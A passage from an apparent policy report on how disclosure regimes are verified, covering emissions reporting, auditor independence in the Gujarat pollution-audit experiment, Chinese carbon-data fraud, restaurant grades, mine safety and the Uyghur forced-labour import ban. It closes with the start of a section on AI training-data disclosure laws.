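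Many reporting companies want the programme to survive. Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm, notes that they use the data to meet foreign legal requirements and to show that American products have a low carbon intensity. The documents DeSmog obtained show oil and gas companies urging the EPA to keep the programme while pressing it to loosen the new methane rules. The two requests are consistent, because sellers benefit most from an official figure when the method behind it produces a low number.

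Ending the programme would also affect schemes that depend on it. At least nine states refer to the federal calculation methods in their own rules. California, New York and several others use a fixed version, but New Jersey's methods for gas utilities could become obsolete if the federal text disappears.

California is now the main place to watch for assurance. Its rule for individual facilities already requires verified reports. A separate law, SB 253, requires company-wide emissions figures from US companies that do business in the state and have revenue above $1 billion. The state's Air Resources Board (CARB) set 10 November 2026 as the first deadline, and WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026) reports that the regulation took effect less than a month before that deadline.

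SB 253 requires limited assurance from 2026, but CARB decided not to insist on it in the first year. According to CARB's *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026), a company could submit existing figures with or without assurance. A company that was neither collecting data in December 2024 nor planning to could send a letter saying so. Companies did not have to explain their methods or name their emission factors, and could choose any credible set of factors for electricity. One reason CARB gave for flexibility was that the EPA had not released its latest factors on the usual schedule, and an outside group had published a version using the EPA's public code.

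This is a reasonable way to start a reporting system, but it makes the first figures hard to compare. Two companies that use the same amount of electricity in the same town could lawfully report different emissions, and readers might not be able to find out why. Anyone who compares the 2026 and 2027 totals will also have to separate changes in pollution from changes in method.

CARB is still writing the rules for later years. It plans to require limited assurance for Scope 1 and Scope 2 from 2027 and expects to move to reasonable assurance by 2030, according to the National Law Review. Fenwick's *CARB Previews 2027 SB 253 Reporting Rules and Confirms Delayed 2026 Deadline* reports that an assurance report would have to name the provider, the standard it applied, the emissions it covered and its conclusion, which would let readers see how much testing the provider had promised. But CARB proposed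 a choice of four sources of emission factors and five assurance standards, according to ISS-Corporate's *CARB Updates on California’s SB 253 Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026). Competitors' figures may therefore differ widely even if auditors confirm that each company applied its chosen factor correctly. The law caps administrative penalties at $500,000 a year, or 0.05 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company it covers.

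The law may not last long enough for any of this to matter. On 9 November, the day before the deadline, a federal appeals court allowed California to enforce the Scope 1 and Scope 2 requirements but held that the Scope 3 requirements probably violate the First Amendment, partly because of concerns about accuracy. A company's Scope 3 figure depends on data from its suppliers and customers or on estimates such as industry averages, and the court found neither accurate enough to justify compelling companies to publish the figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The court did accept that figures for a company's own operational emissions give investors useful facts.

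The appeals court was ruling on a request for a preliminary injunction, so both sides can still argue the full case. It sent back to the trial court the question of whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. If it can't, California will probably be unable to enforce any of the law, including the assurance requirement, which the state has not yet applied.

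## Independence: auditors chosen and paid by the audited

One remedy for an unchecked statement is to make the company hire someone to check it. The SEC's original conflict-minerals rule required this for due diligence, and California plans to require it for emissions. After the Chinese government exposed false carbon data at power plants in 2022, XBRL International's *China carbon frauds highlight need for audit* also argued for audits. But two of the four firms the government named had the job of checking emissions reports and had let false data through.

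### Four questions about independence

An auditor is independent if their income and future work do not depend on their findings. Suppose the state in the river example orders every paper mill to have an auditor confirm its water use. A mill that selects its own auditor can replace one who reports too much, and auditors who want work next year know this. Assigning auditors by lot prevents that, but a mill that still pays the auditor can add a bonus for a favourable result. The state could instead pay auditors from a levy on all mills, but an auditor might then invent a reading without visiting the mill unless someone rechecks a few of the gauges. A mill that receives the only copy of the report can also withhold it and order another.

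A law can get some parts of auditor independence right and others wrong, so a general requirement that the auditor be independent is too vague to be much of a safeguard.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, set up the country's first system of outside environmental audits. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay a certified audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent an annual report to the plant and the state's pollution control board. Among other safeguards, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

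According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), regulators, auditors and plants all said the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000. An audit firm that did all the work would have lost about 16,000 rupees on such an audit, so some firms presumably never took the pollution readings.

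The researchers and the board ran a two-year experiment, in 2009 and 2010, with all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Most were textile factories. They picked 233 of the plants at random and changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an audit firm at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the firm a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 per cent of the readings. Their staff arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
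4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely a firm's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of the firms earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of these plants, which showed how accurate audits were under the old system.

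The legal limit for dust and soot in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit and that 73 per cent were just below it, at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit. The colleges found 59 per cent of plants above the limit and only 19 per cent in that range. If plants had been cutting their pollution just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would also have clustered just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

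The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. The drop did not come only from attracting more honest firms, because some firms worked under both systems and reported more violations at the plants the researchers assigned to them than at their other plants. Some fabrication probably continued, since auditors at the assigned plants still put 39 per cent of dust readings just below the limit, against 14 per cent in the rechecks.

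The reform made no clear difference to whether plants filed an audit, and around 70 per cent did so in both groups. But it made the reports they filed more accurate.

### What the plants did

About six months after the last audit visits, technical staff measured pollution at the plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For organic pollution in wastewater, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit itself (30). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and air pollution barely changed.

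The dirtiest plants made nearly all the pollution cuts, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punishes violations. When its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or had the power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters the strongest reason to cut their pollution.

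The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than its direction. A few very dirty plants raised the average for the group under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimated effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine, since the plants had long records of violations. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

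### Why the four changes cannot be separated

The researchers introduced their changes as a package, so the comparison between the two groups measures only the combined effect. To test every combination of the four changes, they would have needed 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and groups that small would not have given meaningful results.

They also expected some of the changes to achieve little alone. If plants can still choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency will still win business, even with occasional rechecks. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to cover the work. Without rechecks, an auditor paid a higher fee may keep the extra money or share it with the client.

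There are some clues about the effects of individual changes. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as pay for accuracy began, while reports under the old system showed no jump. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but anything else that changed for those plants at the same time could also explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence that the rechecks had their own effect. The experiment did not test random assignment or the central fund alone, so a government that copied only one of them would be relying on economic reasoning.

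The same team ran another experiment in Gujarat at about the same time, on the regulator's own inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose, because the regulator already focused on plants it suspected. It inspected half of all plants less than once a year and the dirtiest up to ten times a year. In the team's simulations, inspections allocated by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

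Random rechecks were part of the successful package in one experiment, while random inspections achieved little in the other, probably because the two put pressure on different people. Any auditor might be inventing readings, so a random recheck threatens them all. A random inspection usually reaches a plant that has little to fear from the board even if it is over the limit. The 2018 study also found that the board had poor information about how much each plant polluted, which honest audits could improve.

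### What makes supplier auditors find violations

In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Retailers and brands rely on such audits to enforce their codes of conduct. In a modern slavery statement, "supplier audits" usually refers to visits of this kind.

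Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The audits covered issues such as child labour, wages, working hours and safety, and auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The study compared audits of the same factory to control for lasting differences between factories.

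| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, not the buyer | 8% fewer |
| At least one auditor had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all women, not all men | About 6% more |
| The team was mixed, not all men | 7% more |
| The best-trained auditor had taken seven more courses | About one more per audit |
| A team member had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
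| The visit was unannounced | No clear difference |

The study has no equivalent of the Gujarat rechecks, so it measures the violations auditors recorded rather than actual conditions at the factory. A team that records more violations may be more thorough or just more pedantic. The auditing company also did not assign its staff at random, although it told the researchers that it chose them mostly for their languages and availability.

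Payment made a much smaller difference here than the whole reform did in Gujarat. One possible reason is that buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid had less power to seek out a lenient auditor. This would suggest that who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays, but that is only a guess because the two studies measure such different things. The finding on training is more useful to anyone drafting a law because rules on independence don't address skill, and an auditor with no conflict of interest can still overlook a falsified payroll.

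### Carbon verifiers in China

China's environment ministry sent 31 teams between October and December 2021 to examine the emissions reports of companies in its new carbon market. *Monitoring companies slammed for enabling false carbon emission reports* (Hou, 2022) describes what the ministry said about the four firms it named.

Zhongtan Nengtou, a consultancy, falsified data on the carbon content of coal. It knew that some plants had kept no coal samples from 2019 and 2020, and suggested that they submit fake ones. Dongmei, a testing institute, issued monthly test reports for plants that had not supplied samples every month.

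The other two firms were supposed to catch this. At SinoCarbon, employees signed reports on verifications they had not taken part in, and the firm ignored falsified test reports and obvious arithmetic errors. Staff from Qingdao Xinuo walked around the sites and took photographs, and the firm claimed to have checked coal quality records that did not exist. One of the four firms complained that the government had exaggerated, but the ministry rejected the complaint, according to Carbon Pulse's *China's environmental regulator rejects company plea over emission data fraud accusations*.

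Payment by the audited companies does not easily explain the two verifiers' conduct, because the market's rules made provincial environment departments responsible for verification and let them hire firms to do it. But there were other conflicts of interest. SinoCarbon had helped the ministry design carbon markets and also advised private bodies on emissions, according to China Policy's *cracking down on carbon cowboys*.

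Before the ministry's campaign, penalties for false reports were low, and the risk of discovery probably was too. The maximum fine was 30,000 yuan, according to Sustainable Investor's *China Identifies Data Fraud in Carbon Market*. At around 50 yuan a tonne, that would buy allowances for 600 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while a large coal plant emits millions of tonnes a year. Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation* reports that Anhui province fined one of its 69 companies 20,000 yuan.

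The government has since made the threat more serious. In August 2023 China's highest court and its top prosecutors declared that the crime of falsifying documents applies to agencies responsible for fraudulent carbon data, CGTN (2023) reported. In 2024 the ministry publicised criminal penalties at two environmental testing firms. China Daily reported that those punished included the people in charge and the staff responsible for sampling, analysis and approving reports. It is too early to tell whether verifiers have become more honest or only more careful with their paperwork.

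### The argument for requiring an audit

The claim that an audit requirement makes statements reliable depends on four premises:

1. Companies obtain the audit.
2. The auditor examines evidence that would reveal a false statement.
3. The auditor reports honestly on that evidence.
4. Someone acts on a bad report, at a cost to the company greater than the gain from a false statement.

If all four hold, a company has good reason to tell the truth. Gujarat's old system failed mainly on honesty, and the other failures followed from it. An auditor who has decided the result in advance doesn't need to collect evidence. The board knew this and gave the reports only a cursory review, so they rarely led to consequences. Around three in ten plants filed no audit.

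The extra random inspections in Gujarat rarely found violations serious enough for the board to punish heavily, though nothing suggests that the inspectors were dishonest. The most visible weakness in supplier audits is in how auditors examine the evidence, because less-trained teams record fewer violations. Auditors may also be less honest when the factory pays them. Smelter auditors can report honestly on a smelter's procedures without establishing where its ore came from.

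In China the evidence was already false when it reached the verifiers, so even a careful verifier working only from documents could have approved Dongmei's monthly test reports in good faith. But the verifiers that the ministry named were not careful, and the fines were too small to matter to a power plant.

### The reply from financial auditing

Listed companies choose and pay the auditors of their accounts, and investors still rely on those accounts. Supporters of audit requirements can fairly say that stock markets could hardly function if payment by the client made audits worthless.

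Financial auditors, however, face checks of their own. Arthur Andersen had approved the published accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created an oversight board to license the auditors of public companies, inspect their work and fine them. The act also requires a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers whose figures are audited, to choose the auditor. Investors who lose money because of false accounts can sue the auditor as well as the company.

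Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of it. The finding on returning supplier auditors gives some support to rotation. But financial auditors need time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may work better for financial audits.

Reputation is another possible safeguard, since a large audit firm has more to lose from a scandal than a small one. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation helps, but conclude from American experience that it is not enough without oversight. Credit rating agencies also have reputations to protect, and the companies whose bonds they rate pay them. In research that Duflo and colleagues cite, one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side.

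The reply shows that companies can pay their auditors without ruining the audit if someone inspects the auditors and can punish them. Gujarat's old rules also let the board strike off dishonest firms, but nobody systematically rechecked readings to identify them. A disclosure law that requires audits but leaves auditors unsupervised would repeat the system of financial auditing that was in place when Enron collapsed.

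Financial auditors also have better evidence. A bank can confirm a balance, a customer can confirm a debt, and a company that invents profits may eventually run out of cash. Fuel invoices provide similar evidence for some emissions, but nothing in a company's accounts would contradict a false claim to have interviewed its agency workers.

Supervising auditors need not be very expensive. Duflo and colleagues estimate that their reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the pollution-control equipment that plants installed, and produced benefits of $7,300 per plant, although they call these figures far from definitive.

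## Which parts of verification the older regimes could not do without

Gujarat's four changes made audits more honest, but the experiment could not separate their effects. The other regimes are even harder to analyse, because legislatures rarely add or remove one part of verification at a time. A part is essential if removing it makes statements uninformative or ineffective, even when the other parts remain.

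### How to test a part

Researchers can test whether a part of verification is necessary by comparing regimes that differ mainly in that part, or by following one regime before and after it gained or lost the part. If the accuracy or effect of disclosures changes, the part is probably necessary. A rise in the number of statements filed is not evidence that it is.

Suppose two neighbouring states make paper mills report their water use, but only one publishes a list of the mills that must file. If gauges show that the reports are equally wrong in both states, their accuracy does not depend on the list. If the mills in the state with the list use less water, the rule's effect on water use may depend on the list, but if that state also raised the price of water that year, the price could explain the difference.

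Comparisons like this are weak evidence. Eight parts can combine in 256 ways, but there are only about a dozen regimes to compare, and most differ in several parts at once. They also cover different subjects. Modern slavery laws contain few checks partly because slavery is hard to detect, so comparing them with carbon markets reflects the difference in subject as much as the difference in law. A part can also look unnecessary because another part serves the same purpose. Only the Gujarat experiments changed anything at random, so the other conclusions rest largely on judgement.

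### Registers and templates

Britain is the best case for a register, because it lacks a complete one and officials there still don't know how many companies ignore section 54.

Registers have done little to improve the content of statements. California's attorney general has a list of the companies covered, and Australia publishes statements on a searchable register, yet researchers judged the statements weak in both places. A register is almost certainly necessary to enforce a duty to file. It is probably not essential for accuracy, though no government has tested a register on its own.

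The best evidence for templates comes from restaurants. Inspectors in Los Angeles County had been scoring kitchens for years before January 1998, when the county began issuing standard grade cards for restaurants to put in their windows. At first, some cities in the county let restaurants choose whether to display the cards. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie report that hygiene scores improved almost as much in those cities as where display was compulsory. A standard format may therefore have been enough to start the unravelling that economists predict. But restaurants may also have expected display to become compulsory soon, as it did by the end of the year in cities containing 80 per cent of the county's restaurants.

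The inspector assigned the grade on the card, so a restaurant could not inflate it. American food companies fill in their own nutrition labels, and although these also have a standard format, nearly half of those in the FDA's 1994 sample misstated vitamin content. A standard format is probably necessary for readers to compare companies, but it is almost certainly not enough to make statements accurate.

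### Independent evidence and someone to examine it

Researchers could test pollution reports against independent measurements, but they have nothing similar for most modern slavery statements. Nobody can tell whether the slavery statements are less accurate, but a company has little to fear from a false statement that no evidence can contradict. Accurate reporting therefore depends on having independent evidence to check it against. This is one of the safer conclusions, although it rests more on logic than on comparison.

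A disclosure rule can have effects even without ground truth to check reports against. Buyers left eastern Congo, for example, before any company had filed a conflict-minerals report. Ground truth also achieves nothing if nobody uses it, as with Germany's chemical test for ores.

The FDA and the Department of Agriculture stopped verifying nutrition labels by random sampling, but the label format and legal penalties remain, and laboratories can still measure a food's vitamins. This would be a good test of whether a regime can do without a checker if the agencies had kept measuring accuracy. They stopped measuring it when they stopped checking, so labels may have become more or less accurate since.

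Private lawsuits are unlikely to have filled the gap. Competitors sue when a false claim costs them sales, so they have little reason to test the vitamin content of every soup. POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its juice label while, according to Shen and colleagues, federal regulators were investigating POM's own claims that pomegranate juice prevents disease. Consumer groups can sue under state laws, but these cases are expensive and have had limited effect on the reliability of food claims.

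Gujarat provides much stronger evidence. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent once auditors were independent and someone rechecked their work, while the plants, the pollution limits and the regulator's powers stayed the same.

But a checker with full access and no financial tie to the company can still produce poor information. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant received an A. In New York, inspections were so inconsistent that a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean the restaurant would be later. Ho found no discernible fall in food-borne illness after New York introduced letter grades in 2010, and found that the system moved inspectors away from more serious hazards to settle disputes over grades.

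Los Angeles may have had a milder form of the same problem. The share of its restaurants with an A rose from 58 per cent when grading began to 83 per cent by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Cleaner kitchens could explain that rise, but so could inspectors who didn't want to deny a restaurant an A over one or two points.

Accuracy therefore depends on a checker with access, and this is the only verdict supported by randomised evidence. That evidence applies to checkers whose own work someone rechecks. The inspectors in New York and the verifiers in China's carbon market give little reason to trust checkers without that supervision.

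### Readers who can use the information

Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which follows the conflict-minerals provision, requires mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The government had already inspected the mines and cited violations, and the public could already look up the records elsewhere. The new duty only put the information in front of investors, so it comes unusually close to testing the effect of that step alone.

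Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines whose owners had to make these disclosures with mines whose owners did not. Citations and injuries both fell by about 11 per cent at the covered mines, relative to the others. Some evidence showed that productivity also fell, which suggests that the mines were spending more time on safety. Share prices responded to the disclosures, and investors appeared more aware of safety when the information was in a financial report.

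Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, a commentary on another version of the study, reports a sample of 151 SEC-registered owners and a 13 per cent fall in injuries. According to the commentary, citations fell per hour of inspection, so the drop does not simply reflect fewer visits.

Congress passed the law a few months after an explosion killed 29 miners at a listed company's mine in West Virginia, so listed companies may have become more careful because of the disaster rather than the law. The explosion alarmed the whole industry, however, not only listed companies. Mines also report their own injuries, so the injury figure is less reliable than the inspectors' citations.

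The conflict-minerals rule comes from the same act as the duty on mine owners and uses the same kind of filing. But an inspector had established the facts that mine owners disclosed, while companies under the conflict-minerals rule had to ask their suppliers. The comparison is imperfect, since a phone maker doesn't control a mine in Congo the way a mine owner controls its own. Still, it suggests that better publicity works when the information is already reliable.

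Restaurant hygiene grades support the same conclusion, though part of the evidence is disputed. Before grade cards appeared, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, Jin and Leslie found, a restaurant with an A earned 5 per cent more on average than one with a B. Inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent.

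*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the fall in admissions after the cards appeared, extending the original study's five years of hospital data to 26 years. The longer record showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began. Admissions then fell across the region as the outbreak faded. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading, it produced almost the same "effect".

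Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintained that admissions in Los Angeles did fall relative to the rest of California. They acknowledged that the fall is clear only when compared with central and northern California, and is insignificant against the rest of the south. They suggested this was because the Los Angeles rule also improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. That is possible, for example if chains raised standards in all their kitchens, but a fading outbreak would explain the same pattern even if the grades had no effect.

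The health benefit is therefore unproven and may remain so. When Ho and colleagues planned a trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, they found that admissions vary so much by chance that even a fall of 20 per cent would be hard to detect. They did not re-examine the findings on revenue and scores, which still stand. Policymakers have relied heavily on the disputed finding about illness. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading after the original study, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 per cent of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. They also note that *Full Disclosure*, which presented restaurant grading as a model for other disclosure rules, relied on the Los Angeles evidence alone.

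Where readers see the information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project that put San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. Intentions to buy from restaurants with low scores fell by 12 per cent relative to those with higher scores. A warning message on the worst restaurants' pages reduced intentions to buy by a further 9 per cent and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

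When a regulator is not going to act on the disclosed information itself, disclosure probably needs capable readers to have an effect. They matter much less for accuracy. Diners could respond to a kitchen's grade, but they could not see that an inspector had been too generous. Attracting readers is also cheaper than checking the information. Printing the Los Angeles grade cards cost little, but the grades depended on about 75,000 inspections in 2003 alone.

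### Penalties

Gujarat provides good evidence that a regime's effect depends on penalties. Nearly all the pollution cuts there came from plants the regulator was likely to punish.

The mine-safety study is the best evidence that a new penalty is not always necessary, because safety improved after a change in publicity. But inspectors could already fine the mines, so the study doesn't show that publicity works without penalties. In Los Angeles, customers penalized restaurants that lost their A grade by spending less at them.

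A penalty that officials never use is hard to distinguish from no penalty at all. Canada can fine a company for a false modern slavery statement and Australia cannot, but there is no sign that Canadian statements are more truthful. A fine written into the law is not enough by itself. We are fairly confident that disclosure duties need some real consequence to have an effect, but it can come from a court, a customer or an investor.

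### Protected insiders

None of the regimes changed only its protection for insiders, so the evidence consists of individual cases. The coltan smugglers who spoke to Global Witness and the victims in Cambridgeshire revealed what industry audits and modern slavery statements had not.

But these people spoke without protection from the disclosure laws, and outsiders found other frauds, such as Volkswagen's, without inside help. Still, nobody knows how many people in similar positions have kept quiet. Protected insiders may be necessary for verifying facts that leave no physical trace, such as whether anyone has interviewed agency workers. This is the least certain of the verdicts, because hardly anyone has tested it.

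### Reversing the burden of proof

Ordinary verification does not work in Xinjiang. The Chinese government runs the labour programmes, and Uyghur workers cannot speak freely to auditors, so even an honest auditor would learn little. Congress responded with the presumption in the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022. The presumption covers goods made wholly or partly in the region or by any company on the official Entity List.

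Suppose an American company imports shirts sewn in Vietnam, and customs officers suspect that the shirts contain Xinjiang cotton. The officers can hold the shirts, and the importer has 30 days to respond. It can show that the cotton came from Texas, in which case the law does not apply, or it can accept that the law applies and try to rebut the presumption of forced labour with "clear and convincing" evidence. According to *New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026), customs guidance from June 2026 makes clear that sworn statements and redacted records are unlikely to be enough. If the importer tries to rebut the presumption, missing records from a single supplier can defeat its case.

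The law allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because the United States had banned imports made with forced labour since 1930. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, a think tank's review of the law's first three years, customs barely enforced the older ban until Congress amended it in 2015. By August 2025 customs had stopped 16,755 shipments worth nearly $3.7 billion under the new act. But Congress also gave customs $99 million for the first year, and the agency built three laboratories to test where goods came from, so the presumption does not explain all of the increase in enforcement.

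By December 2023 customs had released about 2,700 shipments and refused about 2,500, with another 1,000 pending, according to the risk-analysis firm Kharon. In the 2025 fiscal year it stopped about 7,325 shipments and released about 6.5 per cent of them, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The public figures don't distinguish importers who showed that the law did not apply from importers who disproved forced labour. The lower release rate could mean that officers chose better targets, demanded more evidence or faced importers who gave up sooner.

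Companies changed what they bought. *Combating Forced Labor in Global Supply Chains* (Greenfield, Sytsma and colleagues, 2025) found that direct imports from Xinjiang had fallen, although deeper ties to the region remained. Vinyl flooring imports fell by 48 per cent year on year after customs began stopping them in March 2023.

Tomato paste allows a rare comparison between countries with and without the presumption. The BBC chemically tested paste sold in Britain, the EU and the United States. Some of the paste sold as Italian in British and EU shops contained Chinese tomatoes, which supply-chain research traced to Xinjiang. None of the paste sold as Italian in American shops did. One set of samples cannot establish a national pattern, but it is independent evidence about the goods themselves, which most disclosure regimes cannot provide.

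Companies also found ways around the law. In a 2023 KPMG survey, 45 per cent of the companies that had had a shipment stopped had re-exported it to another country. Large Chinese solar manufacturers set up separate production lines with non-Chinese polysilicon for the American market, and may still use Xinjiang material in panels for other markets. There is also no sign that the programmes in Xinjiang have shrunk. The Chinese government reported about 3 million labour transfers in 2023, more than the year before.

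Some prohibited cotton probably still reaches American shops too. Oritain, a company that sells forensic tests of origin, analyses about 1,000 garments from 40 brands each year. In 2025, 90 per cent of the brands had at least one result consistent with prohibited cotton, up from 64 per cent the year before. The share of affected garments may have doubled while remaining quite small. With about 25 garments tested per brand, 90 per cent of brands would have at least one positive result if 9 per cent of garments contained prohibited cotton, and 64 per cent would if about 4 per cent did.

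The rise coincided with a drop in enforcement. Customs stopped only 14 shipments in July 2025, according to CSIS. The value of stopped shipments fell from $483 million in the last quarter of 2023, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, to $69 million in the same quarter of 2025, according to Miller (2026) in *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard*. The government added 43 companies to the Entity List in August 2026, the first additions since January 2025. A month later, members of Congress from both parties were still asking why detentions had declined, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Chris Smith. The timing does not prove that weaker enforcement let the cotton in, since tariffs were also disrupting trade, but a presumption only deters importers who expect their shipments to be inspected.

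China can also make the presumption harder to apply. Reisboard's *Trade Network Could Erode Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* describes new Chinese rules that restrict the collection of supply-chain information, and trade platforms that hold shipping records beyond the reach of American officials. Without these records, an importer that admits a Xinjiang connection will lose its case. If the goods pass through a third country with clean paperwork, customs may never suspect them.

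The EU's Forced Labour Regulation, which is due to apply from December 2027, has no such presumption. It bans the sale and export of goods made with forced labour anywhere in the world, but the authorities have to establish that forced labour took place. If a company refuses to cooperate, they can decide the case on the other available evidence, which moves a little of the burden to the company. The European approach is fairer to an importer with honest suppliers and poor records. But in Xinjiang cases, officials still have to prove what happens in factories they cannot freely inspect, which the American presumption was designed to avoid.

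Reporting rules probably need a reversed burden of proof to work where the company or a foreign government controls the evidence. Confidence in this is moderate, because the American law combined the reversed burden with money, laboratories and the loss of the goods, so its separate effect is unclear. Rules for mines and restaurants worked without it because inspectors could walk in.

### The regimes side by side

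The table compares the parts that each regime has in practice. It leaves out protected insiders, because general whistleblower laws cover many of these companies and nobody has measured what insiders contribute. It also leaves out the burden of proof, which only the Uyghur act reverses. The two Gujarat rows differ only in the checker, so they are the most informative pair.

| Regime | Register | Template | Ground truth | Checker with access | Penalty | Who acts on it | Result |
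|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US conflict minerals | Filings only | Partial | Weak, mostly documents | Rarely | Not used | Campaigners, some customers | Origin mostly "could not determine"; no fall in violence found |
| UK modern slavery | Voluntary | No | Little | No | Not used | Few | Accuracy untested; modest effect at most |
| Australian modern slavery | Filings only | Required topics | Known risks by industry | No | None | Campaigners | 77%, then 66%, left out required content |
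| US toxic releases | Filings only | Yes | Air monitors | Limited | Yes | Campaigners, neighbours | Some reported falls were only on paper |
| EU carbon market | Yes | Yes | Meters and invoices | Yes | Yes | Regulators, investors | UK companies cut emissions about 8% once investors saw totals |
| Gujarat audits, old system | Yes | Yes | Pollution readings | Paid by the plant | Yes | Regulator | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
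| Gujarat audits, new system | Yes | Yes | Pollution readings | Independent and rechecked | Yes | Regulator | About 5% false; pollution fell |
| US nutrition labels | No | Yes | Laboratory tests | Sampling dropped | Rarely used | Shoppers, competitors | 48% misstated vitamins A and C in 1994; not measured since |
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | Yes | Yes | The kitchen | Yes | Yes | Diners | Scores rose 5%; health effect disputed |
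| US mine safety | Yes | Yes | The mine | Yes | Yes | Investors, regulator | Citations and injuries fell about 11% |
| Uyghur act (import ban) | List of banned suppliers | Guidance only | Origin tests and records | Yes, but less active since 2025 | Loss of the goods | Customs | Direct imports fell; some goods diverted |

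## AI training-data disclosures and whether they can be checked

A developer trains an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Much of that data is text and images copied from the web. The finished model contains these numbers, not a readable copy of the data, so a novelist can't open the model and look for her book. The developer has the data but usually keeps it secret.

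The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, measured how much companies disclosed before any law required it. In October 2023 it checked ten leading developers against 100 indicators, and on average they satisfied 37. The average was about 20 per cent on the ten indicators about data, which Shen and colleagues describe as covering matters such as the data's size and processing and whether it included copyrighted or personal material. The overall average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to around 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed some of the questions. The index records whether a company has disclosed something but does not assess whether the disclosure is true.

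### What California and the EU require

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state. The law covers systems released since January 2022 and has no exemption for small companies, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Developers have to post a new training-data summary if retraining materially changes how a system works.

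The summary appears on the developer's website and must cover twelve topics. The developer must describe the sources or owners of its datasets, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and the number and types of data points they contain. It must say whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or aggregate consumer information. It must also explain any cleaning or processing, give the dates when it collected and first used the data, and say whether it used synthetic data, meaning data generated by other AI models.

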